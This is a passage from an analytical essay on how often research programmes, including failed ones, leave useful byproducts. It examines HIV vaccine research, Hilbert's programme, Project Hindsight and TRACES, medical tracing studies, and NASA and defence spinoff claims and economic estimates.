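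HIV vaccine research raised the risk of infection for some volunteers in the STEP trial, and $15.3 billion was spent on it between 2000 and 2019, about 80% of it public money. Harris calls this spending "relatively modest" compared with the results, but he doesn't compare it with other ways of preparing for a pandemic. The net value still looks positive, but it depended on a pandemic happening when it did. An evaluator in 2019 would have seen much the same research with far fewer benefits.

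*How HIV research drives health innovation in multiple diseases* (Corey, Ratevosian and colleagues, 2025) credits HIV research with advances against cancer, heart disease and tuberculosis, according to Fred Hutch's summary of the commentary, *HIV/AIDS research has saved millions of lives globally* (2025). One example is CAR T-cell therapy, which researchers first studied as a treatment for HIV and doctors now use against blood cancers. Corey and colleagues are HIV researchers, and Corey led one of the HIV networks that joined the COVID-19 effort. When POZ, a magazine about HIV, reported on the commentary, it noted that federal funding for their field was under threat.

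Their interest in the budget gave them every reason to collect benefits and little reason to look for grants that led nowhere, though it doesn't make the examples false. The list is also weak evidence about failed programmes in particular. HIV research as a whole produced drugs that keep patients alive, so many of its side benefits come from a field that achieved much of what it set out to do.

### Hilbert's programme

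Around 1900, mathematicians found contradictions in the theory of sets, on which they had hoped to base the rest of their subject. In response, Hilbert set out to write mathematics as a formal system, with fixed axioms and fixed rules for deriving one formula from another. He then wanted to prove, by simple reasoning about finite strings of symbols, that the rules could never produce a contradiction. He also asked for a mechanical method to decide whether any given formula of logic is valid, a task that became known as the decision problem.

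Kurt Gödel published the results that defeated the main goal in 1931. They apply to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs can be checked mechanically. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Give every formula and every proof a number, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers.
2. Construct a sentence G that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G.
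3. If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G. A proof of G would make G false, and the system could verify that the proof exists, so it would contradict itself.
4. The system can carry out step 3 itself, and so can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which step 3 rules out.

Hilbert wanted to prove the consistency of arithmetic using methods simpler than full arithmetic, but Gödel showed that even full arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Gerhard Gentzen proved arithmetic consistent in 1936, but only by adding a principle that arithmetic cannot justify.

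The same year, Alan Turing settled the decision problem. He had to define exactly what a method is before he could show that no method solves the problem. He described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules, and showed that one "universal" machine could imitate any other whose table was written on its tape. He then proved that no machine can determine, for every other machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. A general method for logic would have made this possible, so there can't be one. His definition of computation became a foundation of computer science.

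In this case the failure was largely the useful result. Gödel's theorems prove that Hilbert's main goal is unreachable. Turing's definition also owes something to the negative answer, because a mathematician who finds a working method can present it without first defining every possible method.

The HIV case was different because its tools were the useful result. They had failed against a very difficult virus but worked against an easier one. The main lesson of AIDSVAX, that antibodies against a surface protein are not enough, was true of HIV but would have been misleading for the coronavirus, since the COVID-19 vaccines rely largely on such antibodies. The failure still mattered, because an effective HIV vaccine in the early 2000s would have left less reason to develop Ad26.

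The comparison suggests that researchers learn more from a failure when the goal was precise. Hilbert stated his goal precisely enough for someone to prove it impossible. An alignment agenda with a vaguer aim may lose its funding or its researchers without anyone learning whether the idea was wrong.

Hilbert's programme does fairly well on the four tests. He expected a decision method to exist, so he did not plan for a proof that none does, although Turing was answering the programme's own question. The causal link is plain, because Turing named the decision problem in his paper's title. Alonzo Church had reached the same negative answer shortly before, and Emil Post independently described a very similar machine, so the result did not depend on Turing. It may still have depended on Hilbert, since Church and Turing were both working on a problem he had posed.

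Credit for the computer itself is harder to assign. Konrad Zuse completed a programmable machine in Germany in 1941, apparently without using Turing's paper, and historians disagree about how much the British and American builders took from the paper. No one can add up the benefits and harms of computing and assign a meaningful share of them to Hilbert's programme.

### Why stories cannot give a frequency

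Both programmes are well known partly because they left something important behind. Programmes that produced nothing useful are mostly missing from case histories like these, as they are from collections of serendipitous discoveries.

Suppose a historian finds ten failed programmes that each cost $10 million and left a byproduct worth $100 million. The historian doesn't know whether the ten came from 20 failed programmes or from 2,000.

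| | 20 programmes | 2,000 programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Share that left a byproduct | 50% | 0.5% |
| Total cost | $200 million | $20 billion |
| Total value of byproducts | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Average byproduct value per programme | $50 million | $0.5 million |

If there were 20 programmes, the byproducts alone were worth five times the money spent, and a funder would not need to worry much about whether any programme reached its goal. If there were 2,000, the byproducts were worth only 5% of the money spent. The ten stories would be the same in both cases. Checking them more carefully would remove false claims, but neither that nor finding ten more in the same way would show how many programmes left nothing useful.

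Tideloop's *Random Walk Research* collects 51 discoveries in which the money went to one field and the breakthrough came in another. They include weight-loss drugs that began with lizard venom ordered from a catalogue, and generative AI, which Tideloop traces to a Google team trying to speed up translation. All the cases follow the same pattern, as Tideloop remarks, because they were chosen for it. The collection omits breakthroughs that the funder was aiming for, so it can't show whether research leads to unintended breakthroughs more often than intended ones.

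Case histories can refute the claim that failed programmes never leave anything useful, and they can show how a tool passes from one problem to another. Estimating how often failed programmes leave useful results requires a list of programmes compiled without regard to what they produced. Counts of publications from HIV grants come closer to this than a list of products credited to NASA, because they start with the spending rather than the successes.

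## Studies that trace a finished technology back to its research

Case histories start with a research programme and look for what came out of it. Some investigators have instead started with a technology already in use. They list the advances it depended on, which they usually call "events", and classify each event by what the researchers behind it were trying to do.

These studies list the research events that a technology needed, whether they came from a famous success, a failure or a side project, so the selection doesn't depend on which programmes are remembered as fruitful. Byproducts are a normal part of new technology if most of the events came from people working on something else. If most came from people already working on that technology, Vannevar Bush's "remote and unexpected sources" matter less than he thought. The two best-known studies of this kind, run by American agencies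 in the 1960s, reached opposite conclusions.

### Project Hindsight

Between 1945 and 1963 the Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology, and its managers wanted to know what their weapons had gained from it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) describes how teams of specialists examined 20 systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a transport aircraft, a howitzer and a night-vision scope. Each team worked backwards:

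1. It compared the system with an older one that did roughly the same job, and noted what was new.
2. It asked the development engineers where each new feature had come from, then questioned the people they named, and continued until it reached whoever had the idea first.
3. It recorded an event, meaning a new idea together with the work that first tested it, along with the date, the cost, the funder and the researchers' aim.

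The M-102 howitzer was the simplest case. It was light enough for a helicopter to carry and had about 40% more range than its predecessor. The team traced these gains to five to seven events, including a better steel, a way of welding aluminium and improvements in making propellant. The advance from the first Minuteman missile to the second depended on about 50 events.

The teams had about three months per system. They documented 710 events and estimated that a fuller search would have found two to three times as many. They classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. In 61% of all events, the researchers were trying to meet a requirement of a specific system, and in another 27%, a need common to a broad class of systems. Research done mainly to extend knowledge accounted for less than 0.5%, or at most three events.

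These figures are weaker evidence against the value of basic research than they look. The teams distinguished "directed" basic research, which scientists do to solve an assigned problem, from "undirected" research, which they do to expand knowledge. In 98% of the science events, the scientist knew of a practical problem that the work might help with, which is close to what Stokes called use-inspired basic research. Science also contributed indirectly, since up to 16% of the technology events drew on scientific work done after 1935. If these are added to the science events, just under a quarter of all events involved recent science.

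Spillovers from other sponsors were small. Industry and other federal agencies had spent about $6 billion on research over the same period, nearly 40% of the combined total. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering reasoned that if useful technology arrived at random, these sponsors should have supplied a similar share of the events. Instead, the Defense Department and its contractors had paid for 94%. The department had an interest in this result, since it was testing, among other proposals, the idea that Congress could cut the department's research budget and rely on civilian agencies. The investigators also came mostly from the department's own laboratories and found events through personal contacts, which may have led them to colleagues more often than to strangers.

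To check the method, two teams separately studied the same torpedo. One found almost 40% more events than the other, but its list included about 90% of the other team's events, and the two lists had a similar mix of funders, costs and performing organisations. The counts therefore seem reasonably repeatable. But both teams followed the same rules, so their agreement can't show whether the rules were good.

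### TRACES

The department released preliminary results, and critics attacked the study in letters to the journal *Science* for looking back over too short a period. The National Science Foundation replied officially with *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), which a research institute in Chicago prepared. It covers the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramic materials used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation, in which chemists trap molecules in a frozen gas to study them.

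The investigators divided events into three groups. "Nonmission" research is done to gain knowledge, without special regard for its use. "Mission-oriented" research is done to develop information for a specific application before anyone builds a prototype. The third group covers prototypes and engineering. Some of the histories go back to the 1850s. The history of ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and runs through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism before it reaches computers in the early 1950s.

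About 70% of the events were nonmission research. The National Science Foundation concluded that all five innovations originated in such research.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | 20 military systems | 5 civilian innovations |
| What counted | Improvements on an older system | Everything leading to a new invention |
| Earliest events | About 1945, or 1935 for science | 1850s |
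| Latest events | During the system's engineering | The innovation's first appearance |
| Main result | 91% technology, under 0.5% research for its own sake | About 70% nonmission research |
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |

Critics of Hindsight blamed its findings on its short window, and the timing of the events in TRACES allows a rough check. About 70% of the nonmission events happened more than 20 years before the innovation, as did about 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Suppose there were 100 events, 70 of them nonmission, and we dropped all those that happened more than 20 years before the innovation. Only 21 nonmission events would remain. Of the other 30, between 19 and 30 would remain, depending on the mix of mission-oriented research and later development work. The nonmission share would fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%.

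The window explains a good part of the disagreement, but 41% is still far above Hindsight's half of 1%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of technologies. Comparing a new naval mine with an old one leaves out the physics of magnetism, because both mines depend on it. When an invention has no predecessor, all the science behind it counts. Two of the five innovations in TRACES are also tools for scientists, so we would expect scientists looking for knowledge to have played more than a small part in them.

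The studies also stopped at different points. TRACES ended each history when the innovation first appeared, which excludes later engineering. The Hindsight teams kept counting events while engineers developed the weapon, and about 60% of the events for the second Minuteman happened after development had begun. The studies also classified work differently, which widened the gap between their results. Hindsight's rules classified developing a new material for a particular function as technology, whereas a TRACES team could have called similar work nonmission research.

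Both studies count all events equally, so the transistor counts for no more than a better weld. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering defended this by asking what use a transistor would be in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors were still large and leaky. The computer did need both, but one may still have had much less counterfactual value than the other.

The two agencies hardly disagreed about the history. The defence office accepted that undirected science had been immensely valuable over 50 years or more, and said that all the uses of Newton's or Maxwell's laws would far outnumber its 710 events. Bush could have accepted both results, since Hindsight mostly covers the period after the basic discovery, when he thought planning worked best.

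The Army repeated the exercise four decades later as Project Hindsight Revisited. In *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*, Lyons, Chait and Long (2006) summarise its studies of the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. They identified more than 130 critical events, most of them in the later stages of development. They defined an event more broadly than in the original study and included management decisions, such as choosing a gas turbine for the tank instead of a diesel engine.

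Lyons and colleagues warn that this result is not evidence against basic research, because they counted only what improved on the previous system. For the tank's infrared sights, they could have traced critical events all the way back to quantum theory in the early twentieth century. They chose not to because the Army wanted help managing its current research, and a history of quantum theory would not have provided it. A short window suits that purpose, but it can't settle whether a country should fund physics.

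Neither the original Hindsight nor TRACES measured byproducts directly. Nonmission research has no practical goal, so the 70% in TRACES is mainly evidence for untargeted research. Hindsight's 61% includes research that was aimed at one weapon but used in another. To measure byproducts, an investigator would have to record the purpose of the original research and the purpose it eventually served, then count the cases where they differed.

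### Heart and lung medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps doubted that lessons from weapons research applied to medicine, and in 1976 they published their own tracing study in *Science*. In *From Bedside to Bench* (2003), Grant, Green and Mason described the study's method and then tried to repeat the study.

Comroe and Dripps asked 40 physicians to name important advances in heart and lung medicine, and 40 to 50 specialists then voted on the list. The top ten included heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. With consultants' help, they then listed 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had required. Open-heart surgery alone needed blood typing, anaesthesia, anticoagulants, a machine to pump and oxygenate the blood, and a way to stop the heart and restart it. Comroe and Dripps examined about 4,000 articles and selected 529 as essential.

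Of these key articles, 41% reported research that was not clinically oriented, and 62% reported basic research. Comroe and Dripps defined these categories separately, though people often quote the second figure as if it meant the same as the first. An article was clinically oriented if its authors showed even a brief interest in a disease, unless they did so only in speculation at the end. It was basic if they tried to find the mechanism behind an effect. At least 21% of the articles were therefore both basic and clinically oriented, which puts them in Pasteur's quadrant.

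The 41% is the more useful figure here because it covers research that had no medical aim but proved necessary to medicine. It leaves out any byproducts among the other 59%, which had some clinical interest. A study of one disease may have helped patients with another, and Comroe and Dripps did not count such cases separately.

Richard Smith, an editor at the *British Medical Journal*, called Comroe and Dripps's study unscientific in 1987. Nobody could tell how they had chosen their physicians or counted the votes. Outside reviewers who checked 42 of their lists picked an average of 8.4 key articles per list, compared with 6.7 for Comroe and Dripps.

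Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the work for the intensive care of newborn babies. They surveyed British health workers to find the leading advances. The survey went well enough, apart from a clerical error that listed one treatment twice, but they then ran into two problems they could not solve.

The first problem was deciding what counts as essential knowledge. Doctors had known for some time that giving steroids to women at risk of early labour helps the baby's lungs to mature, but the practice spread widely only after researchers combined the results of several trials. The statistical method for combining trials was therefore essential too, and by the same reasoning so were parts of engineering and mathematics. A stricter definition avoided this, but reduced every history to the same path from laboratory to animals to patients. The investigators also found no method for choosing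 key articles that would give the same list if someone else repeated it independently.

They gave up on the original method and used citations instead. Starting with recent articles on five advances, they collected everything those articles cited, kept the most-cited 5%, and repeated the process until they had four generations of papers. Going back about 17 years, they found that 2% to 21% of the research was basic, depending on the advance.

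Grant and colleagues concluded that the 1976 study was not repeatable, reliable or valid. Their criticism is convincing, but their own figures don't replace the 62%, because they studied a different field over a limited period and warned readers not to make too much of the results. Keeping only the most-cited papers may also favour clinical work, if clinical researchers mostly cite one another and stop citing basic discoveries that everyone takes for granted. The list of what open-heart surgery needed is still good evidence that a treatment can depend on many fields. The percentages depend too much on each study's method to show how a medical funder should divide its budget.

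### Time lags, reuse and the research that left no trace

Backward tracing is more informative about how long research results take to be used. In Project Hindsight, the median gap between a directed basic research event and its use in a weapon's design was nine years, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. In TRACES, nonmission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Judging a programme's byproducts after five years may be much too early. These lags also leave out research that hasn't been used yet, and a study that looks back only 20 years can't find a 40-year lag.

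The Hindsight teams also found that about 20% of their events appeared in more than one of the 20 systems, and they believed that over 80% had been used in at least three applications outside the study. The second figure is less certain because it relies on what the teams heard along the way, while the first comes from their own records. Most of this reuse was within defence, among engineers with similar problems and often the same employer.

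The Air Force's Navaho missile never entered service, but the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering described it as a prolific source of technology for other weapons. When the project began, nobody knew whether the missile should steer by gyroscopes, radio or the stars, and each choice implied a different flight path and different engines, so the Air Force set objectives that were "specific but very generous". Several Army and Navy programmes that also supplied many events likewise combined a definite goal with freedom to try different ways of reaching it.

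This supports the suggestion from novelty search that programmes with room to explore produce more results that others can use, and it shows that a precise goal need not prevent exploration. But the teams noticed Navaho only because successful weapons had used its results. The defence office chose not to study failures for comparison because it considered them extremely hard to define when disproving an idea can be as valuable as confirming one.

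Counting events also misses benefits that aren't distinct ideas. The defence office thought that undirected research had helped mostly by training people, and by producing instruments and reference data. The 23 universities that did most of the department's academic research awarded 25% of American doctorates, but had trained half of the study's contributors who held doctorates. The funding may have caused this, or those universities may have attracted students who already wanted to work on defence.

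From the mix of events and their typical costs, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering suggested that the budget for mathematics and physical science might be about a tenth of the budget for weapons technology. That ratio would make sense only if science and technology projects failed at similar rates, which the study did not measure.

It roughly estimated that the events behind the 20 systems, including the work of making each idea ready to use, had cost about $600 million of the $10 billion that the department spent. The other $9.4 billion paid for research that contributed to other weapons, became useful later or led nowhere, but nobody can work out from the 20 systems how much went to each.

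## How space and defence agencies counted their spinoffs

The Project Hindsight teams traced technologies back to their origins, which is slow work. An agency can more easily show what its research has done for the public by collecting examples from its own staff and contractors. NASA has published such examples since 1976 in a magazine called *Spinoff*. It has also paid economists to estimate how much its research is worth to the country.

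### How NASA built its list

The magazine grew out of budget pressure. Hertzfeld, in *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*, recalls that NASA's budget was large during the Apollo Moon programme and smaller afterwards. Congress and the White House budget office began to ask what economic return further spending would bring. In 1973 NASA prepared a plain report on civilian uses of its technology for the congressional budget hearings. The report attracted enough interest that NASA replaced it with an illustrated annual in 1976.

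NASA's *Spinoff* promotes technology to companies and also makes the case for the agency. *Spinoff 1988* (1988) says it aims to make potential users aware of the available technology and of the "economic and social benefit" it might bring. When NASA published its first agency-wide economic impact report, for the 2019 fiscal year, it had counted more than 2,000 spinoffs since 1976, according to SpaceWatch.Global, or about 45 a year.

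NASA's *Spinoff, 1994* (1994) describes its entries as "a representative selection" of products and processes adapted from the agency's technology. The entries may well represent the range of successful products, but like any collection of success stories, the publication omits projects that led to nothing.

### Tang, cordless drills and the camera chip

The public credits NASA with Tang, Velcro and Teflon, but the agency disclaims all three on its website. General Foods put the powdered drink Tang on sale in 1959, three years before John Glenn took it into orbit. The Swiss engineer George de Mestral patented Velcro in the 1950s after studying the burrs that stuck to his dog. Plunkett discovered Teflon by accident in 1938, twenty years before NASA existed. NASA used all three products and helped to make them famous.

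Cordless tools are a disputed spinoff. NASA (1989) reported that the US Space Foundation had honoured them as an Apollo spinoff, on the grounds that Black & Decker derived them from tools astronauts used to collect lunar samples. But the company had introduced a cordless drill in 1961, before it worked on the lunar drill, so the NASA work may have improved later tools but can't have produced the first.

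The history of one coffee maker is much clearer. An astronaut designed a device for brewing coffee in space, and NASA patented it. A California firm called Elan found the device, licensed it and developed a coffee maker for sale. NASA's contribution is hardly in doubt, but people already had many ways to make coffee.

The most valuable claim of this kind concerns the camera in mobile phones. In 2016 the head of NASA's technology transfer programme told a reporter that NASA had invented it, and that phones contain the "same exact camera" the agency had used on a satellite. In *Fact Checking A NASA Spinoff Claim*, Cowing (2016) asked NASA who had invented the camera, which mission had first flown it and who owned the patents.

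Eric Fossum invented a new kind of image sensor at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California in the 1990s. NASA's administrator wanted cheaper and faster missions, so the agency needed smaller cameras for its interplanetary spacecraft. Existing cameras used charge-coupled devices, which move the electric charge from each pixel across the chip before measuring it and need a lot of separate electronics. Fossum put an amplifier inside each pixel and made the sensor with the process used for ordinary computer chips, so most of the camera's electronics could fit on the same chip.

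This case does well on two of the four tests for a claimed byproduct. Fossum's project was meant to shrink spacecraft cameras, and phones did not yet have cameras. NASA supplied the problem and the money, as Fossum confirmed in a comment under the article. Cowing objected that NASA had never owned the invention, because the patents went to Caltech, which runs the laboratory for NASA. Ownership decides who collects the royalties, but it doesn't affect whether NASA's money led to the invention.

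The case that phone cameras would not exist without NASA is weaker. Another reader, Daniel Woodard, pointed out that at least a dozen companies held related patents from before and after Caltech's, and that digital cameras were already in wide use. Given the size of the phone market, some other company would probably have produced a small, cheap sensor eventually. NASA can fairly claim that phone cameras arrived sooner because of its work, but nobody in this exchange could say how many years sooner.

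### The Chase study

A list of products can't show what NASA's research is worth to the economy, so the agency paid for studies that started from national statistics. The Midwest Research Institute produced the first in 1971. It estimated how much all American research had added to economic growth and credited NASA with a share proportional to its spending. It calculated that the $29 billion NASA spent between 1959 and 1969 would return $207 billion by 1987, or about $7 for every dollar. This estimate can't show whether NASA's research was as productive as the American average, because the institute assumed that it was.

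Chase Econometric Associates tried to estimate NASA's effect separately. Evans (1976), in *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending*, describes the method:

1. He estimated how fast the American economy's potential output had grown each year, and subtracted the growth that extra labour and capital could explain. The remainder is growth in what economists call total factor productivity, which they use as a measure of technical progress.
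2. He looked for variables that tracked this remainder between 1960 and 1974. He settled on NASA's research spending, all other research spending, the mix of high- and low-technology industries, and the share of the country's productive capacity in use.
3. He assumed that research takes time to matter. Its effect on productivity growth began two years after the spending, peaked in the fifth year and ended by the eighth.

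The resulting equation was:

g = −1.81 + 0.426N + 0.074R + 0.031M − 0.157C

g is productivity growth. N is NASA's research spending and R is all other research spending, each as a share of gross national product (GNP) and weighted over earlier years to allow for the delay. M and C are the deviations of industry mix and capacity use from their averages.

The coefficient for NASA is almost six times the coefficient for other research. If the equation is right, the country could have raised its productivity by moving research money to NASA. An extra $1 billion for NASA in 1975 would have added nothing to output until 1979, when it would have added $0.26 billion. The annual gain would have risen to $4.26 billion in 1984 and stayed there. Evans calculated a return of 43% a year, or 38% without the assumption that the gains last forever.

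He then put the estimate into Chase's model of the whole economy, which projected that GNP would be $23 billion higher by 1984 if NASA spent an extra $1 billion every year from 1975. Supporters of the space programme described this as a return of $23 for every dollar, but that compares one year's gain with one year's extra spending. Over the full ten years, Hertzfeld reports, Chase projected a total gain of $83 billion from $10 billion of extra spending, or about $8 for every dollar.

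The General Accounting Office (GAO) reviewed the study for Congress at the request of Senator William Proxmire, a well-known critic of government waste. GAO concluded in *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development* (1977) that Chase had not convincingly proved the benefits were as large as it stated. The auditors also doubted that the result mattered much for NASA's budget. They wrote, in a passage quoted in Pike's *NASA Technological Spinoff Fables* (1995), that "similar effects could be obtained by other forms of government spending", such as defence procurement or energy research, and that tax cuts were a comparable alternative.

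This objection is clearly right about the jobs and sales that any government spending creates. Evans wrote that NASA's short-run effects were much like those of most other programmes, but these effects made up only about $2 billion of the $23 billion. The other $21 billion was supposed to come from better technology and higher productivity, which a tax cut would not obviously deliver. For this larger part, the objection holds only if the gap between NASA's coefficient and the one for other research isn't real.

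There are good reasons to doubt the gap. Hertzfeld reports that Chase tried about 60 versions of the equation and kept the one it thought best. Chase had only 15 years of data, and NASA's spending rose and fell once in that time, so anything else that rose and fell at the same time could have produced the correlation. NASA's research spending was also about 0.25% of GNP, less than the error in measuring GNP.

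In 1980 NASA asked Chase to repeat the work with data covering a longer period and more careful measurements. The estimated effect of NASA's research was no longer statistically different from zero. The Bureau of Labor Statistics applied a similar method to individual industries and found a positive effect in three, no clear effect in 16 and a negative effect in 33. Hertzfeld thinks the method is too crude to detect an effect of this size, so he doesn't conclude that the research was worthless. That seems right, but it leaves the 43% figure without support. Economists have since looked for better evidence on the moon programme and defence research by comparing places and industries that received different amounts of money.

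### What NASA's economic impact figure measures

NASA now publishes a different kind of estimate. NASA (2025) reports that its work in the 2023 fiscal year generated more than $75.6 billion in economic output, 304,803 jobs and $9.5 billion in taxes. These figures mostly measure the effect of its spending, though readers could easily mistake them for the value of its discoveries.

According to the full report, NASA (2024), the total covers the agency's own activity and the purchases, wages and consumer spending that follow from it. When NASA pays a contractor to build a rocket, the contractor buys metal and pays engineers, who then buy groceries, and the model adds up the output at each stage. The 2021 estimate worked the same way. NASA (2022) used a commercial model called IMPLAN and the agency's spending on labour and procurement to estimate a total of $71.2 billion for that year, on a budget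 of $23.27 billion.

A total of this kind would be much the same if every experiment failed, as long as NASA paid the same people and suppliers. The GAO's objection therefore applies more strongly to this total than to Chase's estimate. The total also leaves out what the workers and factories would have produced if NASA had not hired them. It may interest members of Congress with a NASA centre in their district, but it does not measure how often research leaves useful byproducts.

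NASA has also made claims that outsiders could not check. When it publicly cited "$4.00 returned to the economy", Cowing asked for the basis of the figure. NASA Watch's *NASA Economic Math* (2016) reports that the agency had not answered a month later.

### Chapman's survey and "ten cents on the dollar"

In 1989, the Chapman Research Group directly asked companies how much they had sold or saved through the applications that *Spinoff* had reported between 1978 and 1986. According to NASA, the study covered 441 cases. NASA's technology had made an acknowledged contribution to sales or savings in 342 of them, and Chapman could put a figure on that contribution in 259. Chapman found no acknowledged commercial gain in the other 99 cases, more than a fifth of those NASA had chosen to publicise.

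| Use | Cases with a figure | Sales and savings |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 18 | $10.0 billion |
| Industrial | 107 | $5.8 billion |
| Medical | 31 | $2.0 billion |
| Consumer products | 18 | $1.3 billion |
| All other uses | 85 | $2.5 billion |
| Total | 259 | $21.6 billion |

NASA said the total might be "only a fraction of the real value" of its spinoffs. But John Pike, a space policy analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out that only about $5 billion in the same study came from products, processes or companies that would not have existed without NASA's technology. NASA had contributed something to the other $16 billion, but its share could be a small percentage of the sales. Commercial aircraft accounted for more than $10 billion of that $16 billion.

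Pike compared the $5 billion with NASA's total budget from 1978 to 1986, which was about $55 billion, and called it a return of "ten cents on the dollar" (it is closer to nine). He was right to insist on products that depended on NASA. His ratio isn't really a rate of return, but it is a useful correction to the claims of $7 or $23.

The $5 billion is mostly sales, so the net benefit could be well below or well above that figure. Suppose a company sells $100 million of a new instrument and spends $90 million on labour and materials. Those workers and materials could have made something else, so the gain to the economy may be closer to $10 million. If buyers would otherwise have bought a decent substitute, some of the new sales also replaced sales of that substitute. But a patient may value a medical device at far more than its price, and sales figures don't include the difference.

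The dates of the costs and sales don't match either. Hertzfeld examined 87 inventions by NASA contractors and found that they took an average of 5.2 years to go from first NASA funding to first commercial use. Some of the products in Chapman's survey must therefore have come from research that NASA funded before 1978, while much of the research it funded in the mid-1980s would not have reached the market by 1989. Pike's ratio leaves out the cost of the earlier research, and it includes the cost of the later research but not its eventual sales. These two errors partly cancel, though nobody knows by how much.

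A larger problem is that most of the $55 billion went to missions. NASA built and flew the Space Shuttle and ran satellites and planetary probes, and Pike's calculation gives all of this a value of zero. If the government wanted the missions anyway, the spinoffs cost only what NASA and the companies spent adapting the technology. Another consulting firm, Mathtech, had used this reasoning in 1977 for nine of NASA's more successful innovations. It found benefits of $3 to $340 for each dollar spent on further development and transfer, with the highest for a zinc-rich coating.

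| Estimate | Benefit per dollar | What counts as the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Midwest Research Institute, 1971 | $7 | NASA's spending, 1959–69 |
| Chase, 1976 | $8 or $23 | Extra research spending over ten years, or in one |
| Mathtech, 1977 | $3 to $340 | Adapting and transferring nine successful innovations |
| Pike, 1995 | About $0.10 | NASA's whole budget, 1978–86 |

Much of the range comes from which costs each estimate counts. Mathtech's choice is useful for deciding whether a technology transfer office is worth its budget when the missions will go ahead anyway. To test the claim that spinoffs alone justify the space programme, Pike's is more suitable. It is also the better guide to a programme that missed its goal, because such a programme has no successful mission to set against its cost.

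Pike was less careful elsewhere. He complained that earlier studies had assumed an average return for NASA's research, which is true of the Midwest Research Institute but not of Chase. He credited NASA's aeronautics research with a return of four to one by dividing $10 billion of aircraft sales by an aeronautics budget of $2.5 billion, although by his own account NASA may have contributed only a little to those sales. He also called NASA's return about 100 times worse than the commercial economy's. This would imply that ordinary businesses get back $10 for every dollar they invest, but he put their typical return at 20%.

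Aircraft sales made up almost half of Chapman's total, but they are poor evidence that research produces unplanned benefits. As Pike noted, NASA's aeronautics research specifically aimed to improve commercial products, so better airliners were an intended result.

### Patents, people and the problem of credit

Researchers can use patents to look for spinoffs without relying on companies' estimates. Pike quotes a German study by Ulrich Schmoch and colleagues (1990), who used patent data to follow technology out of space research. They concluded that the spinoff rate was "very low in highly specialized space projects". They very rarely found a technology that came exclusively from space research and spread to an unrelated field. In most cases, both the original work and its later uses served several purposes, inside and outside the space industry. Many of the standard examples of spinoffs dated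 from the research boom of the 1960s.

Companies also put few of NASA's own patents to commercial use. By the end of the 1970s they had used 54 of the agency's 3,512, or 1.5%. Hertzfeld prefers to count the 54 as a share of the 197 patents that companies had licensed non-exclusively, which gives 27%. But a company that takes a licence already thinks it can use the invention, so the 27% doesn't measure how often NASA's inventions found a use. Contractors commercialised about 20% of the inventions they asked to keep the rights to. In all these figures, commercial use means that a company used the invention in production or put it on sale, whether or not it made money.

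Patent counts leave out benefits that can't be patented, such as workers' skills. In 1978 the European Space Agency published a study in which economists from Strasbourg interviewed firms that held most of its major contracts. The sample included more than 80% of the contractors, so it avoided much of the selection bias that affects *Spinoff*. The firms reported benefits worth 2.7 times the value of their contracts. New technology accounted for 22.4% of these benefits, while 34.6% came from a more skilled workforce and the ability to keep experienced teams together. Companies could use those people on other work, and about two thirds of the benefits appeared outside their space business.

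The 2.7 figure is probably too high, because the contractors estimated their own gains, some of which were forecasts, and the economists left out any losses to competitors. Still, like Project Hindsight, the survey suggests that a list of products omits an important part of what a research programme produces.

Historians working for NASA have come to share some of these doubts. In *Historical Studies in the Societal Impact of Spaceflight*, which NASA published, Dick (2015) admits that the agency "seldom parses its claims very finely". In the same volume, the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge examines medical technology and finds spinoffs a problematic concept, because they make coherent stories for the public but may not reflect the main ways NASA contributes to science and technology.

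The historian Andrew Butrica examined two of NASA's larger claims. The first was that NASA played a major part in the early development of integrated circuits. Butrica asked how far the Apollo programme had improved their manufacture and found no simple answer. The second was that the industry in microscopic mechanical devices, now worth billions of dollars, began at NASA. Butrica found that the agency had worked so closely with Stanford University that it could not take the credit alone.

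In 1975 the consulting firm Mathematica estimated how much sooner four technologies, including integrated circuits, had come into commercial use because NASA needed them, and valued the head start at $7 billion over ten years. This is the right kind of question, but Mathematica chose four successes and did not subtract any costs, and Butrica's work suggests that the head start is hard to measure.

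### Defence and "Beyond Spinoff"

Defence officials and their allies have used the same argument. In the 1980s, supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, urged his administration to say more about the programme's civilian benefits when defending the budget.

John Alic and colleagues argued in *Beyond Spinoff* (1992) that American policy had long relied on the appealing assumption that government-funded defence research would automatically produce useful civilian technology at no extra cost. They thought this had never been quite true, because companies had to invest heavily to turn a military technology into something civilians would buy, and did so only when they saw a market.

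The microwave oven shows how long a spinoff can take to become a popular household product. Percy Spencer, an engineer at the radar manufacturer Raytheon, noticed in 1945 that microwaves could heat food. Raytheon was selling an oven within two years, but it was as big as a refrigerator and far too expensive for most homes. A popular countertop model did not arrive until 1967. Radar research gave Raytheon the essential component and the chance observation, but the company still had to develop an oven that households could afford.

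Alic and colleagues also argued that conditions for spinoff had been unusually good in the 1950s and had since worsened. Early jet aircraft, computers and electronics had to meet fairly similar requirements in military and civilian use, so a company could apply its experience with one to the other. Later weapons needed more specialised technology. Secrecy and elaborate purchasing rules also encouraged companies to keep their defence divisions separate from their commercial ones, which made it harder for people and ideas to move between the two.

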